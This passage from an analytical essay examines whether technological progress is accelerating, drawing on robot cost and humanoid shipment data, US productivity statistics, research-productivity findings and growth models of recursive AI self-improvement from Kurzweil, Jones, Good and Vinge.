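Computers improved so quickly largely because transistors could shrink, but a robot arm gains little from being smaller. It has to reach across a car and lift a door that weighs about as much as it did in 1990, so its motors, gears and joints must stay large and strong. Engineers can make these parts lighter and more precise, but they can't halve their size every few years and still have an arm that does the same job.

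The robot arm also makes up only about a third of the cost of a working system, the IFR estimates. The rest goes on software, computers and other equipment. If a $150,000 system includes a $50,000 robot, a 44 per cent fall in the robot's price, as happened between 1990 and 2001, would reduce the total by only 15 per cent, to $128,000, with other costs unchanged.

Much of that remaining cost is site-specific engineering. A company can copy a program onto a million computers at almost no cost, but someone has to adapt each robot installation to its product, machines and floor plan. Specialist firms called system integrators do this work, and Müller describes them as "quite often the bottleneck". Small and medium-sized companies in particular tend to lack the expertise. Electronics and car makers bought nearly half of all new industrial robots in 2024. They often make the same product in huge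 numbers, so they can spread the engineering cost.

Perception and movement also proved much harder to automate than people had expected. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose formula Nordhaus used, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight and movement, so these abilities feel effortless even though they require enormous processing. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard mainly because they are not very good at it.

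Factories get around Moravec's paradox by delivering every part to the same spot in the same position, so that a robot can repeat a fixed movement without seeing anything. Engineers then have to build the surroundings to suit the robot, which is one reason the rest of the system costs so much. Moravec expected more powerful computers to overcome robots' difficulty with perception. If he was right, robots could improve slowly for decades and then quickly, once their software could cope with unfamiliar objects and places, and this is the best argument for expecting the next forty years of robotics to differ from the last forty.

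### Service robots

Most robots outside factories are service robots, which do useful work for people in places such as warehouses, hospitals and homes. At the end of 2001 the world had an estimated 12,000 service robots for professional use. More than a quarter worked underwater, and others demolished buildings, assisted surgeons or milked cows. In 2025 companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half of them transported goods.

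Sales of professional service robots rose by 24 per cent in 2025, more than twice the growth rate of industrial robot installations. A growth rate over a longer period would not be reliable, because the IFR's figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and the IFR strongly discourages comparisons between its reports. Still, annual sales have clearly grown from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand. A wheeled cart on a flat warehouse floor avoids most of Moravec's problem because it doesn't have to grasp anything.

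Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37 per cent more than the year before and about 57 for every new industrial robot. Most are mass-market household machines. A chart of "all robots" would therefore mainly show sales of domestic appliances, much as a count of household computers that includes smartphones mainly shows the spread of phones.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Humanoids are the fastest-growing category of robot, but there is no agreed count of them. The IFR's first count of humanoids was about 7,000 sold in 2025. It covers robots taller than 140 centimetres for professional use, including those without legs, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The research firm IDC counted about 18,500 humanoids for the same year, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). Many humanoids on the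 market are small models for shows and classrooms, which may explain much of the difference.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Sellers again provides IDC's figure, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three others. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the highest estimate, which comes from the head of a Chinese industry body.

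| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Close to 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 by Chinese makers |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 by China |

Growth is very fast on any of these counts. IDC's total was 432 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Counterpoint's was almost 300 per cent higher. But the percentage rate already seems to be falling. IDC's figures imply that shipments nearly tripled from about 4,700 humanoids in the first half of 2025 to 13,800 in the second half, then less than doubled to 25,000 in the first half of 2026.

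Counterpoint recorded shipments of more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, which brought the year's total to over 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Bank of America expected 90,000 for the whole year. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship about 52,000 more in the last three months to reach that figure. By the highest Chinese count, they had shipped almost half of it by June.

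Few of these robots do factory work. IDC estimates that about 70 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. About 30 per cent went to real-world work, up from 16 per cent in 2025. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (Yang, 2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown, in which manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots together. By comparison, factories install roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in half a year. Most of the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

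The robots in use mostly repeat one task in one place. Sellers describes Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics that has moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. At another company's sites, it moved about 25,000 with roughly 98 per cent accuracy, which would mean about 500 failures if accuracy is the share of successful moves. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months, or roughly 400 per working day. Wang (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* that the company Aitu is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric in Chinese garment factories. Aitu gives a success rate of 97 per cent for one type of product and one type of fabric.

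The strongest sign of progress on Moravec's problem comes from homes. In September 2026 Figure published tests in 30 homes that were new to its robots, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version of the software without Figure's data on human behaviour. Adding that data multiplied the success rate by about six, without better motors. If failures were independent, a robot that succeeds 56 per cent of the time would finish three such tasks in a row only about 18 per cent of the time.

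### Do humanoids break the older pattern?

By Counterpoint's count, makers shipped about as many humanoid robots in nine months of 2026 as there were industrial robots worldwide in 1982. The number of industrial robots was also growing quickly then, though not nearly as quickly as the number of humanoids is now, and its growth slowed sharply within fifteen years. Almost all technologies that succeed, and many that fail, have high percentage growth while their numbers are small.

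Engineering each site also still costs money. Humanoids sold for an average of about $29,600 in the first half of 2026, but employers pay Agility about $500,000 to try out Digit in their own operations. The IFR's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers are running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots". The IFR adds that most current uses are specialised, often need a remote human operator, and lack a strong business case in industry.

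Plans and forecasts for humanoid robots over the next few years vary widely. Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in late 2026, and Elon Musk said it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 a week. That rate would be about a million a year, more than all the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in full production use in factories and supply chains by 2028. Customers' announced orders are closer to Gartner's forecast. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put up to 1,000 in warehouses over four years if trials succeed.

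A general-purpose robot that could learn a new job without a system integrator would remove much of the cost that held back earlier machines. It would still need motors and gears, which improve slowly, but its software could improve at the pace of AI. Figure's results make such a robot more plausible than it was two years ago. A rise in the number of tasks that one robot can do reliably in unfamiliar places would be better evidence of progress than a rise in shipments, because shipments to laboratories and exhibitions can grow very fast even when robots aren't becoming more capable.

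## Productivity and research statistics

Computing prices, household surveys and robot counts all describe particular machines. They can support a forecast about technology as a whole only if computing is representative of it. Productivity statistics provide a test of this because they cover nearly the whole business economy. If computers and robots had sped up technological change in general, business output per hour of work should have grown at an increasing rate.

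"You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," the MIT economist Robert Solow (1987) wrote in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review of a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. The remark, which became known as the Solow paradox, was originally about factories. Cohen and Zysman believed that "Programmable Automation" had revolutionised manufacturing, but added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He pointed out that productivity growth had slowed everywhere during the supposed revolution, even in Japan, which was then in the middle of its robot boom.

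### American productivity since 1948

Economists use two main measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, which rises when technology improves but also when workers get more equipment or better training. Total factor productivity is output divided by a combined index of labour and capital, so it excludes those other causes. American labour productivity grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). More capital per hour contributed about 0.9 percentage points and a more skilled workforce 0.4. The remaining 0.8 was growth in total factor productivity (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). This growth is the usual proxy for technological progress, though it also includes economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms.

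The table shows growth in total factor productivity. The last row comes from the 2026 release. The other rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs*, which uses an older name, MFP, for the same measure.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 1960–73 | 2.0% | 35 years |
| 1973–81 | 0.0% | No growth |
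| 1981–97 | 0.7% | 99 years |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 2005–18 | 0.4% | 174 years |
| 2019–25 | 1.0% | 70 years |

Productivity growth was fastest before 1973, when few people had used a computer. The timing of later advances in computing also makes it harder to treat computing as representative of technology in general. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing fell fastest between 1985 and 1995. But the yearly index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows total factor productivity growing by only 0.2 per cent a year from 1985 to 1990.

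Labour productivity then grew faster. The labour productivity index, also published as FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), rose by about 1.6 per cent a year from 1987 to 1995 and 3.1 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004. Much of the increase came from computers. Firms that made computers and chips became far more productive, and other firms bought the cheaper equipment in large quantities. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites studies that attribute to information technology nearly all the improvement in total factor productivity in the late 1990s and more than a third of all productivity gains since 1974.

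The revival lasted about ten years. From 2007 to 2019, labour productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year, about as slowly as before 1995, although smartphones and cloud computing spread in those years.

People may feel that new products are arriving faster than ever even during a slowdown. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviews seven explanations of Solow's remark, the last of which is that people count innovations on an arithmetic scale when they should use a logarithmic one. If an economy with 1,000 products adds 50 in a year, its range of products grows by 5 per cent. Once it has 10,000 products, it must add 500 a year to grow at the same rate. If it adds 200, people will see four times as many new products as before, but the growth rate will have fallen to 2 per cent.

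### The figures for 2025 and 2026

US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew while hours worked did not change. In *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, Mutikani (2026) reports that economists and policymakers expect spending on artificial intelligence to bring significant productivity gains.

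A single quarter is a poor guide, however. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth for the same quarter at 3.6 per cent, and growth in the previous quarter was 2.1 per cent. Annual figures can also be revised. Early in 2026 the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised estimated average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year without any change in estimated output.

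Labour productivity grew by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, well above the 1.5 per cent of 2007–19 but almost the same as the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. Total factor productivity growth slowed from 1.5 per cent in 2024 to 0.8 per cent in 2025, a year when many more Americans started using generative AI. These figures neither confirm nor rule out an effect of AI, which could easily be a few tenths of a percentage point, too small to distinguish from revisions to the data.

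### Why robots hardly appear in the statistics

Triplett's first explanation of the paradox is that computers made up a small share of the capital stock, so they were not everywhere in an economic sense. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. If income from firms' computers is 1 per cent of national income and the stock of computers grows by 20 per cent a year, computers add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

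This explanation became weaker for computers over time. Their share of real American investment in equipment rose from near zero in 1975 to more than 27 per cent in 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. That figure overstates their share of spending because it values computers at constant prices, while their actual prices were falling rapidly. Still, companies spent nearly $500 billion on new computer equipment in the 1990s.

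Robots still account for only about 0.3 per cent of American investment in equipment, and about 2.1 per cent of capital spending even in manufacturing, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Robots Are Not Coming* (2022). Spending on information technology took off about ten years after businesses began to adopt it in the early 1980s, while investment in robots has grown but stayed fairly close to its initial level. Robots therefore have much less economic weight than computers, although popular accounts group the two together.

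Robots make up a small share of investment, but their effect on productivity may be large relative to that share. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots had added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. But labour productivity in American manufacturing, which uses most of the country's industrial robots, grew by only 0.1 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown by 0.3 per cent a year since. The average since 1987 is 2.0 per cent, which implies growth of more than 3.5 per cent a year before 2007.

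Some of that earlier growth came from the computer industry, where statisticians count a faster machine as more output. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues examined manufacturing industries that use information technology to test the common view that computers had resolved the paradox. They found little sign that productivity grew faster in the industries that used it most after the late 1990s. Where productivity did rise, output had usually fallen and employment had fallen further, which does not fit the usual idea of a technological revolution.

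### Gordon's case for the inventions of 1870–1970

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argues that the slowdown happened because computers changed life less than earlier inventions did. Between 1870 and 1970, electricity, running water, sewers, cars, telephones, modern medicine and household appliances transformed nearly everything people did. Gordon cites an estimate that a North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year to carry 35 tons of water. Inventions since 1970 have mostly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information.

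He also argues that many of the earlier gains, such as bringing running water into homes, could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner and then stopped getting faster. This is the S-curve argument applied to the whole standard of living. It fits his estimate that total factor productivity grew barely a third as fast after 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970.

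In an earlier paper, Gordon asked readers to choose between two packages. One has all the technology available in 2002, including a laptop and indoor plumbing. The other adds everything invented over the next ten years, such as Facebook and the iPad, but has no running water or indoor toilets. Almost everyone prefers the plumbing. The test favours whatever is oldest and most necessary. People would also give up electricity before farming, but that doesn't show that technology advanced faster in the Neolithic.

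His productivity figures are stronger evidence, and they support the same conclusion as Smil's chronology but don't depend on ranking inventions. But Edison and Benz did their best-known work before 1890, and the fastest productivity growth didn't begin until around 1920. If the great inventions took several decades to affect productivity statistics, computers might too.

### Paul David and the electric factory

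The economic historian Paul David made this reply in *Computer And Dynamo* and in a shorter article in 1990. In 1899, nearly two decades after Edison's first power stations, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

The delay came from the design of older factories, where one steam engine or water wheel turned a long overhead shaft and belts connected the shaft to every machine. Owners packed the machines close to the shaft, often on several floors. When they first bought electric motors, many replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work,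 build lighter factories on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings, and firms had little reason to abandon the old ones before they wore out. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

The comparison with factory electrification explains well why computers did so little for productivity before 1995. A company that puts a computer on every desk but keeps its old paperwork is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts. The comparison does not explain why the revival in productivity growth that followed lasted only ten years. After factories electrified, productivity growth stayed high for about half a century.

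The comparison with electricity's forty-year delay is too flexible to support a forecast. Forty years from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s leads to the early 1990s, just before productivity growth revived. Forty years from the IBM PC leads to 2021, and forty years from ChatGPT leads to 2062. An analyst can account for almost any period of disappointing growth by choosing a suitable starting date. Computing also became cheaper far faster than electricity had, which should have given firms a stronger reason to adopt it quickly.

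### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson used an accounting argument to explain why measured productivity gains lag behind the adoption of new technology. A firm that adopts a new general-purpose technology also has to train staff, write software and redesign its procedures. Productivity statistics count this work but mostly miss the valuable assets it creates.

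Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to reorganise its work around a new computer system, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The next year all 100 return to production and make 112 units. Measured productivity is now too high, because the new way of working contributes to output but the statistics do not count it as capital. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

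There is good evidence that these hidden assets exist. Thompson and colleagues cite research finding that each dollar a company spends on computer hardware is associated with about ten dollars of extra market value, presumably because investors also value the software, skills and procedures that accompany it.

But the correction is too small to explain the slowdown after 2005. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that true total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level in 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it in 2017. Correcting for this adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over that period, whereas official growth slowed by 1.3 points, from 1.7 per cent a year to 0.4. The correction explains less than 0.3 points of the slowdown, because the gap was also widening before 2004, so the correction raises growth in the earlier period too.

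### Could the statistics be missing the gains?

A broader version of the argument is that digital technology brings benefits that prices don't measure. When a free map on a phone replaces a paper map that cost money, measured output can fall even though people are better off. Coyle and Hampton cite British telecommunications, where the price per byte of data fell by about 90 per cent in the decade from 2010.

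Productivity statistics have always been incomplete, so measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the omissions grew much larger. In *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*, Baily, Gordon and colleagues (1988) found that measurement errors explained only part of the slowdown after 1973.

Labour productivity grew by 2.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. At the earlier rate, output per hour in 2019 would have been about 15 per cent higher. To explain the slowdown after 2007, uncounted benefits would need to have grown by about 15 per cent of all business output in twelve years. Syverson found in 2017 that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger where people used information technology more.

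Coyle and Hampton's price data also suggest that official figures missed more before the slowdown than after it. From 2000 to 2005, the official price index for chips fell by about 6 per cent a year, while their average cost of CPU computing fell by 36 per cent. From 2005 to 2015 the figures were 5 and 19 per cent, and from 2015 to 2022 both were about 3 per cent. Correcting the index would raise measured growth most in the years when it was already high. However, Coyle and Hampton cite a study by David Byrne and colleagues that measures chip output by counting transistors, and finds both a smaller boom in the 1990s and a milder slowdown after the late 2000s. Mismeasurement probably explains only a little of the slowdown.

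### Did slower progress in chips cause the slowdown?

Coyle and Hampton argue that slower progress in computing did not end the revival, because productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, a decade before the date they give for the slowdown in computing. They conclude that computing power is "not the binding constraint on growth" and that the difficulty is organisational. Only a minority of firms seem able to use digital technology to raise their productivity.

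The argument from timing is weaker than they suggest, because the slowdown in their own CPU figures began in 2005. In separate research, Thompson found that firms' ability to use newer chips explained a substantial part of their productivity growth after that year, so the switch to multiple cores probably hurt productivity somewhat.

Their broader conclusion still seems right. CPU computing became almost 90 per cent cheaper between 2005 and 2015, yet productivity growth was poor throughout. Even in information and communications, the industry closest to the technology, British labour productivity growth more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–19, although the sector remained the fastest-growing in the economy.

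### How many researchers Moore's law needs

Productivity statistics measure what technology delivers, but economists can also measure the effort that goes into improving it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. That number is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so a company that spends $100 million on research when such a worker earns $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. The measure therefore includes spending on laboratories and equipment as well as on people.

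The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a continuous growth rate of roughly 35 per cent a year, while research effort grew more than 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about once a decade. At 2014 productivity, the research effort of the early 1970s would have increased the number of transistors by only about 2 per cent a year.

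Each doubling became harder because engineers had already used the easier methods. Intel's first microprocessor had features about 10 micrometres wide. By 2014 the company was selling chips it called 14-nanometre. Their features were too fine to print in one exposure with the light sources then in use, so manufacturers had to print some layers in several steps. They also had to develop new materials and transistor shapes to stop current from leaking.

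Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in crop yields, in medicine and across individual companies. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen by nearly half, so research productivity had fallen about 41-fold. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further studies with similar results, and the science and economics blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that reached the same conclusion outside the United States.

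The finding depends heavily on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so each effective researcher in 2014 added over 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971. By that measure, ideas had become vastly easier to find. Transistor counts also leave out lower power use and other improvements from chip research. But percentages are the right measure for a claim about exponential growth, and the finding seriously weakens the idea that Moore's law sustained itself. Companies kept the growth rate constant by spending more and more, and a rising rate would have required research effort to grow even faster.

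### Exponential computing, linear results

To find out what people get from all this computing power, Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields: chess programs, Go programs, American weather forecasts, protein shape prediction, and BP's exploratory offshore drilling.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Growth of computing power per year |
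|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 95% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

In each field, performance rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power. The relationship is Y = a + b log₁₀ C, where Y is performance, C is computing power and b is the gain in the table. If C grows exponentially, Y grows linearly, so progress by these measures would accelerate only if the doubling time of computing power kept shrinking.

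The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Reducing it by one more degree would take about a thousand times as much computing power, or roughly 17 years of growth at 51 per cent a year. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height requires eight times as much calculation. Looking further ahead in chess also requires rapidly increasing calculation. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million.

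The shares in the third column measure how closely performance and computing power moved together. Two series that both rise for decades will match well even if something else, most obviously better software, caused part of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 processor, years before IBM's Deep Blue beat him with far more computing power. They defend a causal interpretation by citing experiments, such as the weather service's tests of whether longer calculations give better forecasts. Those tests show that computing power helps, but not that it caused 94 per cent of the improvement.

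Two of the fields also have little data. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding reported enough information to use. The oil analysis covers only BP and removes a time trend in which drilling with the same computing power became 14 percentage points less successful each year. BP's growing computing power would have offset only about ten of those points, which implies an overall decline too rapid to have lasted long. The estimate for oil is therefore rough at best.

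Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 242 points means that the stronger player should score about 80 per cent, or four points for every one the opponent gets. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies that ratio by four, which could equally be called exponential improvement. Forecast error in degrees and the share of successful wells are harder to reinterpret, and both have a limit, since an error cannot fall below zero or a success rate rise above 100 per cent.

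The study also helps to explain how computing could improve so much while the economy grew so slowly. Thompson and colleagues found that 1 per cent more computing power improved performance by between 0.02 and 0.11 per cent. If the gain is 0.05 per cent, computing power that grows by 50 per cent a year improves performance by about 2 per cent a year. If its growth slowed to 20 per cent, performance would improve by only 0.9 per cent a year. Nobody has shown that a single figure applies to the whole economy, but 2 per cent a year is close to the long-run growth of American labour productivity.

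## Models that turn the past into a forecast

A forecast that extends the growth in computing speed to 2050 is only as good as the reason for thinking that whatever drove the growth will continue until then. Modelers write that reason as an equation, so that readers can find and check the assumption that produces the acceleration.

### Kurzweil's equations

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts from a feedback: people use computers to learn how to build better computers. He wrote it out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge,

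V = c₁W,

and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed,

dW/dt = c₂V.

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t), where exp(x) means e to the power x. The growth rate, c₁c₂, is constant, so computers that help design computers produce ordinary exponential growth, not acceleration in the strict sense.

Kurzweil gets acceleration by adding N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assuming that N also grows exponentially: N = c₃ exp(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both speed and resources, so

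dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W.

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is a double exponential,

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)],

where W₀ is a constant that sets the scale. All the acceleration comes from the growing resources. If N levelled off, growth would settle at a constant rate. If N merely kept pace with an economy that grew by 3 per cent a year, the doubling time would halve about every 23 years.

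The model can be checked against Kurzweil's own numbers. He fitted a curve to the calculations per second that $1,000 buys on twentieth-century machines, giving 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). On this curve, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, so the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. By his equations, the resources should also have risen 3.4-fold. He put them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would imply almost $300 billion a year in the age of mechanical calculators. Real spending on computing must have grown far more than that, so by his equations growth should have accelerated far more than it did. The curve also implies a doubling time of less than 11 months in 2026, compared with 1.7 years for recent AI chips.

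### When knowledge becomes infinite

A stronger feedback gives a more dramatic result. Suppose that knowledge grows in proportion to its own square, dW/dt = kW². Dividing by W² and integrating gives 1/W₀ − 1/W = kt, or

W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t).

W becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, at t = 1/(kW₀). If W starts at 1 and k is 0.02, knowledge at first grows by 2 per cent a year, and W becomes infinite in year 50. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the earlier example of a singularity.

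How W grows depends on the exponent a. If dW/dt = kWᵃ and W starts at 1, the solution is W = [1 − (a − 1)kt]^(−1/(a − 1)), except when a is 1. In that case, W grows exponentially. Every path in the table starts at 1 and at first grows by 2 per cent a year.

| Exponent a | Growth rate | Knowledge after 50 years | Knowledge after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 2.3 | 36 |
| 0.9 | Falls | 2.6 | 1,024 |
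| 1 | Constant | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| 1.1 | Rises | 2.9 | Infinite |
| 2 | Rises | Infinite | – |

After fifty years, the paths for exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 differ by about 10 per cent. Estimates of the speed of some early calculators differ by a factor of three, so nobody could tell the two paths apart using a historical series of that length. Yet the path for 1.1 reaches infinity in year 500, while the path for 0.9 never does. With an exponent of 1.01, the path reaches infinity in year 5,000.

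Kurzweil rejected the infinite version. He found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy appear to be finite, and he thought a double exponential fitted the data. He therefore proposed a milder feedback, dW/dt = W + W ln W, which he based on the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had suggested that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this was too high, because the internet does not become twice as useful to each person when it doubles in size, and he preferred n log n. His equation produces a double exponential with no singularity, like Ord's example of growth proportional to A log A. This result depends on a disputed rule of thumb about networks, since Metcalfe's version would have replaced W ln W with a W² term and made knowledge infinite.

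### The economists' equation

Economists use a more general equation, which separates the people doing research from the knowledge they build on:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ.

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it improves each year.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that converts effort into improvement.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. At 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
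- φ measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. It is positive if earlier ideas help and negative if the easy discoveries are already gone.

Charles Jones published this model in 1995, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(φ−1). If research effort stays fixed, φ plays the same role as a in Kurzweil's model. Growth slows when φ is below 1, holds steady when φ is 1, and explodes when φ is above 1. A φ of 0.5 means past discoveries help researchers, but too little to stop growth from slowing.

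Growth can still be steady with φ below 1 if research effort keeps rising. When L grows at a rate n, L^λ grows at λn, while A^(φ−1) shrinks at (1 − φ)g, where g is the growth rate of technology. The two balance when

g = λn/(1 − φ).

Moore's law gives a rough value for φ. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, or 6.7 per cent a year. If λ is 1, 1 − φ is 6.7/35, and φ is about 0.8. Engineers were already designing chips on computers throughout those years, so the estimate includes any effect of better chips on their work.

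φ is much lower for the American economy as a whole. Research productivity in the United States has fallen about 41-fold since the 1930s. If total factor productivity roughly tripled or quadrupled over the same period, φ is around −2.

### Good and Vinge on machines that design machines

The number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, so if φ is below 1, the equation implies an eventual slowdown. The best-known arguments for acceleration are based on the possibility that machines could take over the research.

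In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

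Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the coming technological singularity focused more on speed. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, but people can imagine the results beforehand, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines that ran such simulations even faster would bring a change as large as the one from animals to humans. He also thought this change could come from computer networks, links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain.

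In both arguments, L depends on A in the economists' equation. If the effective number of machine researchers rises in proportion to the level of technology, dA/dt is proportional to A^(λ+φ), and growth explodes whenever λ + φ is above 1. The argument is serious because growth can explode even when φ is well below 1. The sum is 1.8 with the values for chips, but about −1 with the values for the whole economy, in which case growth slows. An explosion in one technology would not automatically spread to the others.

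Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. As Cunningham and his colleagues point out, a machine that designs a slightly better successor starts an explosion only if the gains do not shrink too quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this condition as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. An improvement in AI's research ability has to produce enough further research to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement, so on this view no particular level of intelligence guarantees an explosion. Suppose the first improvement is worth 10 points and each one makes possible another nine-tenths as large. The total gain then never exceeds 100 points. If each improvement instead makes possible another 1.1 times as large, the total grows without limit.

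### Must another S-curve follow?

Kurzweil expects growth to last for a different reason. In his reply to Tuomi, he argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one's S-curve flattens.

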